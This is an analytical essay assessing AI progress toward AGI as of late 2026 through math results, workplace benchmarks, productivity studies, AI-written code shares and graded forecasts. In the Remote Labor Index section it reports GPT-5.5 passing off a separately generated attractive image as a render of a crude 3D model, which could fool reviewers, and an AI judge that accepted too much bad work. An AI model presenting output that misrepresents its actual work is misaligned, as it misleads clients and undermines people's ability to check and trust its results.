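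Neither complaint explains away one result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The Apple team suggested that the model had seen many towers in training and few crossings of that kind. This looks like a real weakness with unfamiliar problems in a model from early 2025, and ARC-AGI-2 showed much the same weakness in other models of that period. It is weak evidence about models that have since learned dozens of strange games without instructions.

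### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics requires a great deal of knowledge, unlike ARC, but it can still test models on unfamiliar problems because a proof that didn't exist can't have been in their training data.

The number of problems marked as solved can overstate the number of new solutions. A website tracks the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but in some cases somebody had only rediscovered an older solution. OpenAI applied a stricter standard in the summer of 2026. It used an internal version of Astra to obtain new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, and formalised the arguments in Lean, a language in which a computer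 checks every step. Willison (2026) understood the computing cost to be less than $2,000 per problem, but OpenAI's wording, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, suggests $2,000 for all ten.

Willison also noticed that the number of problems the model had tried and failed to solve was missing. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that it had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the problems it tried, and recalled Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that it had failed at the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By then, AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems on a list kept by Epoch AI.

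One of those seven questions, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes further computer checks that confirmed both the original and a later 76,000-line version. Alpöge recalled guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

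*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong in December 2026, gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds than any single result can. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992 through 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The list doesn't depend on which problems a company chose to announce, so it addresses most of Willison's complaint. It also shows failures, since most of the 100 problems were not resolved in those six months.

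djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, and found no support for it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade.

### Is success confined to fields with checkable answers?

Sceptics can accept all of this and reply that mathematics is a special case. *ARC-AGI-3* states that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics and most programming meet both conditions. For example, a specially written program can check any proposed solution to the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, even though no solutions are known yet.

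The reply is largely accurate about the successes so far. ARC's puzzles have one right answer, its games show when a player has completed a level, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. But the reply makes the achievement sound easier than it is. Mathematicians have been able to check one another's proofs for centuries and still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis. A checker can reject a false step, but it can't identify which of the countless true steps lead towards the theorem. A person or a model has to choose which steps to pursue, and by Alpöge's account Claude did part of that work.

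The undisputed successes may also reflect a selection effect. Success is harder to recognise where answers are hard to check, so these successes would come from checkable fields even if models were equally good elsewhere. However, METR found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, in the same month as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This suggests that models are weaker at judgement, though one group's opinion of one kind of task is weak evidence.

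The second half of the claim, that models can reason only about things they already know well, is less convincing. *ARC-AGI-3* says that domain knowledge does not limit human reasoning, unlike that of models. This is doubtful, since a brilliant chemist may reason badly about contract law. The claim about models also became harder to maintain once Astra had mastered games that need almost no knowledge, unless OpenAI had trained it on many similar games.

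Chollet and his colleagues expect companies to automate one field after another, starting where the work is profitable and where the data and the programs that check a model's answers are affordable. If they are right, models could eventually do most paid work while remaining poor at learning anything nobody prepared them for. Such a system might meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is based only on how well a system does the work, but it would not meet Chollet's.

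## Can models do whole jobs?

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Before OpenAI existed, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed a similar "employment test", which a machine would pass by doing the jobs people are paid to do. The AGI Society includes it in its list of tests for general intelligence. Although a job involves more than its tasks, researchers have mostly tested models on tasks because they are easier to set and mark.

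For a bookkeeper at a small firm, adding up receipts is a task. The job also includes noticing that three receipts are missing, finding out who has them, and deciding whether an odd payment is a mistake or fraud. The owner may ask for "the usual report" and expect the bookkeeper to remember what went into it last year. The work continues for years, colleagues make plans that depend on it, and the bookkeeper has to answer for a wrong tax return. A model could add up receipts perfectly and still be hopeless at working towards unclear goals, coordinating with colleagues or taking responsibility for the result.

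### How small errors add up

Length makes work harder even when each step is easy. Suppose a job takes n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of one another, then

chance of finishing correctly = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9 percent | 99% | 90% | 61% |
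| 99.99 percent | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would finish only about 37 percent of 100-step jobs. Cutting its error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that to about 90 percent, so a small improvement per step can look like a sudden new ability.

The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that checks its work. If the agent catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, 99 percent reliability is as good as 99.9 percent. Retrying also helps, since five independent attempts at a job with a 37 percent chance of success have about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one correct result. But someone or something has to recognise the correct result, and the failed attempts must do no harm. Both conditions usually hold for writing a computer program with good tests, but not for making payments, where a payment to the wrong person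 does harm. The attempts may also not be independent, because an agent that misunderstands the request once may misunderstand it all five times.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, matches receipts in an inbox to charges in a bank account, and looks up personal details in an old claim. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency that only its user can explain, and ask about it.

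When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6 percent of the tasks. Two other leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, finished 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task and finished 13.9 percent of the tasks when it took one action at a time. By the formula above, that would mean it got each action right about 99.4 percent of the time.

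The agents' mistakes followed a pattern, though. The agents were good at clicking and coding, but they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. One agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and went ahead with a 372-megabyte download. Better checking might prevent many of these failures, which more accurate clicking would do little to fix.

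### Day-long tasks and freelance projects

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 compare models directly with professionals, with very different results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list, following international standards. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

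*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of these comparisons, tied 14 percent and lost 26 percent. The model therefore did better than the human experts on tasks that take them about seven hours on average. This is probably the best evidence that a model can "outperform" people in the charter's sense.

A strong GDPval result is better evidence that a model can do particular tasks than that it can do a whole job. Each task comes with a written brief and any files the model needs, though it may have to look things up online. The model can't ask the client a question or revise its work after feedback. Somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the material, and that work can be a large part of an account manager's job.

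The Remote Labor Index, from Scale Labs and the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI on real projects that clients had commissioned on the freelance platform Upwork. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, an average of $600 each. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. Clients wanted, for example, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, or a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

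The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8 percent in July 2026, or 38 projects, up from six. (The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give 16.1 percent.) Some of the improvement came from better conditions. The first agents had an hour per project, and the later ones had up to 24 hours, more software, and a second agent that criticised their work until it passed. But GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3 percent under the new conditions, so the model mattered too, even allowing for Fable 5's larger budget.

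Brand and Burnham suggest that models do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval because the Index's projects are longer and mostly visual, and models are weaker with images and video than with text. But length may matter less than this suggests. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's chance of success did not fall as projects took humans longer, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizons. An agent may finish in minutes digital art or coding that would take a human hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Success depends on how many chances the agent has to go wrong, and human hours are a poor measure of that, so the error formula does not imply that AI will take over short jobs before long ones.

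Checking the work is hard. One project asked GPT-5.5 to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model, with realistic pictures of that model. It delivered a crude model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the project. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted too much bad work. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent.

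These results help explain when AI saves a worker time. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, briefing the model and checking its work takes c hours, and the result is usable with probability p. If the person has to start again whenever the model fails, then

expected hours with AI = c + (1 − p) × t

Using GDPval's seven hours, GPT-5.2 Pro's 74 percent and an assumed hour for briefing and checking, the expected time is 2.8 hours, a saving of 60 percent. For a 29-hour project with a 15.8 percent chance of success and an assumed three hours for briefing and checking, it is 27.4 hours, which saves almost nothing. If briefing and checking took five hours, the freelancer would be better off without AI. These figures slightly understate the savings, because people can often salvage part of a failed attempt. Still, a model can be very useful to a professional long before anyone could leave it to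 do the job alone.

### What Astra's workplace scores measure

GPT-6 Astra scored between 41 and 73 percent on three tests of professional work that OpenAI published at its launch.

| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline tasks, partial credit) | Complete long pieces of work across several programs | 65.7 | 70.2 | – | 72.6 |
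| Agents' Last Exam | Reproduce the results of experts' past projects | 53.6 | 55.5 | – | 59.3 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 18.1 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 41.4 |

Astra's 72.6 percent in the top row is its share of the credit for reaching checkpoints, not the share of tasks it finished. OSWorld 2.0 tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An expense claim with every detail right except the amount would earn most of the credit, but an accounts department would still reject it. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8 percent of the credit while finishing only 20.6 percent of the tasks. Astra presumably finished more than 20.6 percent, but certainly less than 72.6 percent.

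The score on *Agents' Last Exam* probably has the same problem. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built this test from projects that experts in 55 fields had already completed, often over days or weeks. In June they found that Claude Fable 5 earned full marks on 22 percent of the public tasks and about 40 percent of the available credit, averaged across difficulty groups. OpenAI reports 48.7 percent for the same model, which is much closer to the share of credit, so its figures probably measure credit. In that case, Astra's 59.3 percent isn't the share of projects it completed either. The best agent in June, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, completed 24 percent of the tasks and none in the hardest group.

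Sun and colleagues traced about three-quarters of another agent's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, usually for lack of specialist knowledge. This weakness is different from the forgetfulness in OSWorld 2.0, and better-trained models might overcome it fairly easily. But employers often want something that doesn't exist yet and that they can't describe precisely, and the exam leaves out this part of a job, which is one of the hardest. Its designers rejected tasks like "design a role-playing game with monsters", because nobody could say objectively whether the result was right. They preferred tasks like reproducing an existing game exactly, which can be marked reliably.

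AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business programs. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on it, the largest improvement in the table. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran its own version and got 69 percent for Astra and 60 percent for Sol. Astra scored higher than Sol on both versions, but its two scores differ by 28 points and Sol's differ by 42, so neither version gives a reliable figure for the share of office work that AI can automate.

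Artificial Analysis also tested Astra on an adapted version of GDPval, the benchmark missing from OpenAI's launch materials. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol, which on the usual scale means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 percent of the time. Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. On simulated projects lasting several weeks, with linked tasks and thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points above Sol, although its work was less well presented. Astra seems to be better than Sol at long projects but slightly worse at ordinary office tasks, which few employers would expect of a person.

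An employee may not learn much from a single project, even a long one. The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) therefore gives agents connected professional assignments, so that what they learn in one can help with the next. This is closer to a test of a whole job, and of the continual learning that Hassabis and Patel want.

These tests also don't cover physical work. In November, Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The setup also tests whether a model can learn from its own practice, as people in manual jobs have to.

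### Whether AI makes workers faster

All these tests measure what a model can do on its own. METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon estimates, also tested whether AI helps skilled people with their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. Most of those who used AI chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

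| Who estimated | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38 percent |
| Economists, in advance | −39 percent |
| The programmers, in advance | −24 percent |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20 percent |
| Measured result | +19 percent |

The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI and still believed it had made them faster. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Two were the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects and the size of those projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In the earlier formula, t was small because the programmers were experts, p was low, and c used up whatever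 time the AI saved.

Becker and colleagues point out that the result is weak evidence about beginners or new projects. One participant, in the LessWrong post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, admitted to holding back large, open-ended work, on which AI might have helped more, and expected the finding to be out of date within months. The most durable part is the gap between the programmers' impressions of their speed and their measured times. That gap is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much AI has helped them, including the impressions of people paid to build it.

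METR tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones 4 percent less. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the change in time were −38 to +9 percent and −15 to +9 percent, so both included no effect. By then, many programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30 and 50 percent said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

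METR concluded that AI probably saved more time than it had measured, but its data couldn't show how much more. The programmers' reluctance to give up AI is also evidence that it saves time, since people rarely keep using a tool that wastes their time. But the first group wrongly thought AI was helping, so the time saved still has to be measured.

METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, who estimated in the spring that AI had doubled the value of their work, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. Value can rise more than speed if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Still, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

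### What employment figures can show

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, the effect should be visible in the labour market. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a report by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, or about 17,000 a month. The count includes only companies that gave AI as the reason in regulatory filings.

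Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can be too high or too low. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because of AI. Another may use AI instead of replacing people who leave, which doesn't count as a layoff. Overall employment figures don't isolate the effect of AI either, because interest rates, trade and the business cycle also affect employment.

A small effect on employment so far would be poor evidence that models are weak. OpenAI released Astra only in September 2026, and firms take much longer than a few months to reorganise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53 percent of the population used generative AI within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. But using a chatbot requires none of the slow changes to firms and laws that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Cheaper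 work can also increase demand. If a website costs half as much, more businesses may commission one, so the number of designers need not fall by half.

High benchmark scores are equally poor evidence that models can replace workers. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would change jobs more than abolish them, because people would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. Programmers have already seen some of this change. A firm might then need fewer people, or the same number might produce more. The charter's definition of AGI doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. A model could outperform people at most tasks in an occupation while everyone in it kept their job. Whether OpenAI could then call the model AGI would depend on whether "work" in the definition means tasks or whole jobs.

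## Which promises and forecasts of 2025 held up

Whether AGI exists depends on how it is defined, but anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed. By December 2026, many of the forecasts that optimists and sceptics made in 2025 had come due. The best-known disappointment of that year, though, was a promise about a product that people could try the same day.

### The launch of GPT-5

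OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman had been promoting it for months (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day*, 2025). At a briefing the day before the release, he told journalists that it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" and called it a "significant step" towards AGI (Goldman, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, 2025). At the launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert (Smith, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*, 2025).

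Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making mistakes that no expert would make. Quartz describes maps that labeled Oregon "Onegon" and Oklahoma "Gelahbrin", and timelines with invented presidents such as "Willian H. Brusen". GPT-5 also failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, which takes one subtraction (x is 0.79). Colin Fraser, who had tested o3's addition in April, showed that GPT-5 got a proof about whether 8.888… equals 9 wrong. Some bars in OpenAI's own launch charts didn't match the numbers printed on them, which Altman called a "mega chart screwup", according to Ynetnews' *Nightmare weekend*.

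Many complaints were about the software that decides whether a question gets a quick answer or longer reasoning. VentureBeat reports that for many users it seemed to choose the quick answer by default, while OpenAI was removing the older models that people had relied on. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman said this software had broken for part of the first day, so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He let paying users go back to GPT-4o and admitted that the launch had been "more bumpy than we hoped for".

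Because the software was broken on the first day, screenshots from that day are poor evidence of what GPT-5 could do at its best. But the fault doesn't excuse OpenAI, which had advertised "the best answer, every time", because choosing well between quick and slow answers was part of the product. Reviews were mixed. Willison, who had early access, called GPT-5 "my new favorite model" and "competent". Marcus saw the same "ridiculous errors and hallucinations" as before, according to The Week's *GPT-5*. "Competent" falls far short of doctorate-level ability in everything, though it would have been a respectable review if Altman had promised less.

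### Below the promises or below the trend

Independent tests suggest that GPT-5 was not a setback for AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the model's time horizon with those of its predecessors. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second gain was smaller but took less time, so the horizon grew at a similar rate. It doubled every 6.4 months on average in the roughly 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.2 months in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

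Older benchmarks made progress look slower. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, but GPT-5 added only a few points. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that a model close to full marks has little room left to improve. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-4 scored 67 percent and GPT-5 scored 93.4. The gain was only 26 points, but GPT-5 failed a fifth as many problems as GPT-4.

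GPT-5 did not stand out on every newer test. Wildeford's *GPT-5* found that the model failed to beat Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, on the first two ARC-AGI sets. Its score on FrontierMath was an advance but in line with the trend, and it led a test of research skills by less than the margin of error. Users were also comparing GPT-5 with the four-month-old o3 rather than with GPT-4. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* argues that frequent releases make each step feel small even when the steps add up to fast progress.

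Quartz reports that the errors revived the debate about whether scaling up had reached its limits. GPT-5 was a bad test of scaling. Epoch AI estimated that its final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, released earlier the same year, because OpenAI was concentrating on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch expected the next flagship model to use more than GPT-4.5 had, and OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far. GPT-5 fell well short of Altman's promises but stayed close to the trend, and people who took it as a sign that progress was ending were wrong.

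### Ninety percent of the code

The most disputed forecast of 2025 came from Dario Amodei in March. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

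He didn't say whose code he meant, but he was talking about programming in general, and in that sense the forecast failed badly. After six months, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI was writing about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production.

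In the autumn, Amodei defended a narrower version of the forecast, telling Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked if that meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the real average at about 50 percent of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's shared software. Counting every script that people ran once and discarded might bring the share close to 90 percent, but few people would have understood Amodei to mean that.

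Later figures come from Fortune (2026), which quotes Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's Claude Code; Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026); EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026); and Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026).

| Date | Code counted | Share from AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Code by people in a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, including code AI only "significantly assisted" | 42% | EconoTimes |
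| October 2025 | Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Code across Anthropic, by Cherny's account | "pretty much 100%" | Fortune |
| April 2026 | New code at Google | 75% | EconoTimes |
| June 2026 | New production code merged at Anthropic | More than 80% | Ghosh |
| October 2026 | New code in a survey by the software company JetBrains | 47% | Cross |

Amodei's forecast seems to have come roughly true at Anthropic six months to a year late, but it was still false for the industry as a whole 19 months after he made it. The table also shows that Cherny's "pretty much 100%" in January was higher than the figure the company gave in June, which is a reason to distrust offhand remarks. Redwood Research had advised people to rely on Anthropic's precise, official numbers instead.

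Even a true 90 percent would mean less than it sounds. If AI writes a share s of the code and people write as much as they did before, then

total code = human code / (1 − s)

If AI writes 90 percent of code and people write as much as before, the amount of code grows tenfold, but the amount of useful work grows by less. Kwa suggests that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing, and that some of it is low-stakes code worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. If people write 100 lines and AI writes 900, and each AI line is worth a tenth of a human line, the total is worth 190 human lines, less than double what people wrote. Redwood Research also guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive.

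Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on a technology blog, revisited the forecast a year later. Its author had marked the anniversary in a calendar, expecting a laugh, but by 13 March 2026 thought that AI might well be writing 90 percent or more of new lines of code, and that Amodei had been wrong mainly in being "too facile". Much of the new code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI had added to programmers' work as well as taking over some of it.

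### The scorecard

The next table includes forecasts that proved too high, too low and about right. Most of the wording comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a post in a yearly series that collects and grades such statements. Altman's words come from Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026). The verdicts on forecasts due in 2025 mostly follow these two sources. The verdicts on forecasts due later rest on test results and events described in earlier sections.

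| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models "solves a millennium prize math problem in 2025" | End of 2025 | Missed; a later OpenAI model solved one in 2026 | *2025 in AI predictions* |
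| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Partly true: some companies used agents, with little visible effect on output | Intelligibberish |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage | End of 2025 | Correct | *2025 in AI predictions* |
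| The X user @chatgpt21, 2025 | "75% on humanity’s last exam by the end of the year" | End of 2025 | Missed; a high score was 37.2 percent | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-6 "will probably be trained on more compute than GPT-4.5" | GPT-6's release | Correct | Epoch AI |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Correct, if a 50 percent success rate on software tasks is enough | *2025 in AI predictions* |
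| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | 2026 | Largely right about proving theorems | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Much too low | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met | *2025 in AI predictions* |
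| David Patterson, 2025 | "zero chance" of not having AI "capable of doing all jobs" | End of 2026 | Not met | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Humanoid robots for the home will be "all demo and very little product" | End of 2026 | Not yet due | *2025 in AI predictions* |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2025 | Two-week time horizons "around the start of 2028" | Start of 2028 | Probably about a year too late | *2025 in AI predictions* |
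| Andrej Karpathy, 2025 | "it just feels like a decade to me" | About 2035 | Open | *2025 in AI predictions* |

Musk has the poorest record here, and he has repeatedly pushed back his forecast. In 2024 he expected AI to overtake any single human in 2025. In 2025 he expected it in 2025 or 2026, and in 2026 he expected it in 2026 or 2027.

OpenAI's forecast is the most surprising entry. The company expected "very small discoveries" first and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Companies that sell AI have a reason to exaggerate, but OpenAI badly underestimated what its own models would do in mathematics a year later.

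The best-known forecasts from expert panels can't be checked yet. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to assist with 18 percent of working hours by 2030, up from 2 percent. The AI Futures Project has already graded its own *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted for 2025. At that pace, something expected within a year would take about 18 months.

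### Why a list of hits and misses can mislead

Several of these forecasts are hard to judge because their wording is vague. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, which was nearly impossible to prove wrong, and people can disagree about what counts as joining. Companies did use agents that year, which would be enough on a generous reading, but agents still failed nearly every freelance project in the Remote Labor Index that October.

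The record also depends on which forecasts are counted. *2025 in AI predictions* found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but cautions that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. People who expect little to happen in a year seldom post about it. Sceptics' forecasts can also be very safe. Marcus was right that no system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, but even Brundage had bet on only eight by the end of 2027.

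A raw success rate has the same weakness, because a forecaster can raise it by predicting easier things. State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own forecasts in public, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Those figures can't show whether its forecasters are better judges of AI than Marcus or Amodei.

Forecasts that come true late are harder to score. McLau's forecast that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved failed in December 2025, but OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem the following autumn. A list that marks forecasts only as right or wrong treats this error of less than a year the same as an error of fifty years. The forecast was close enough to be very useful to someone deciding whether to start a doctorate in mathematics.

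Probabilities allow a fairer comparison, because they show how surprised each forecaster should be. If one person gave the actual outcome a probability p and the other gave it q, then the first person's advantage is

advantage in bits = log₂(p / q)

Redwood Research reads Amodei's "three to six months" as about a 65 percent chance of success within six months, which leaves a 35 percent chance of a miss. A sceptic who had put the chance of a miss at 75 percent would be ahead by log₂(0.75 / 0.35), or 1.1 bits, close to Redwood's own guess of "a little over 1 bit". That should roughly double the odds one gives that the sceptic is the better forecaster, but two or three good forecasts from Amodei could erase that advantage.

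### Who erred more, and about what

On forecasts due in 2025, optimists were wrong more often than skeptics, and by larger margins. Their worst forecasts were that AI would surpass people at everything or take their jobs. One enthusiast expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Skeptics made mistakes too. In 2023 Jessica Taylor expected that models in 2025 would still fail at simple word puzzles, such as writing a 20-word sequence with certain words repeated exactly two or three times in a row. She later said she had underestimated reasoning models.

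The errors changed direction in 2026, at least for mathematics and software. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, published ten qualitative forecasts, two for each of five kinds of task. It gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of the year and about a 20 percent chance of managing the harder one, which means an average of five successes out of ten.

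| Kind of task | Easier task | Harder task | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Easier one done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Organise a wedding for 100 | Easier one unclear; wedding far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Make one of over ten minutes that could pass at a festival | Neither done, easier one close |
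| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as the author's favourites | Easier one probably done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Easier one done; harder one done "in spirit" |

With more than four months to go, AI had managed three or four of the ten, and the author judged that it was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. The author had also forecast that METR's time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought this was clearly too low.

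The birthday party is the most informative row. Several AI systems had perfect scores at the olympiad, but there was no documented case of an agent arranging a party for twenty children and correctly handling the cake, invitations and allergies. The author thought anyone willing to spend more effort and money than a child's party warrants could perhaps get an agent to do it. The author also conceded that tasks which are easy to specify in a forecast are disproportionately easy for AI, so lists like this one may exaggerate AI's general progress.

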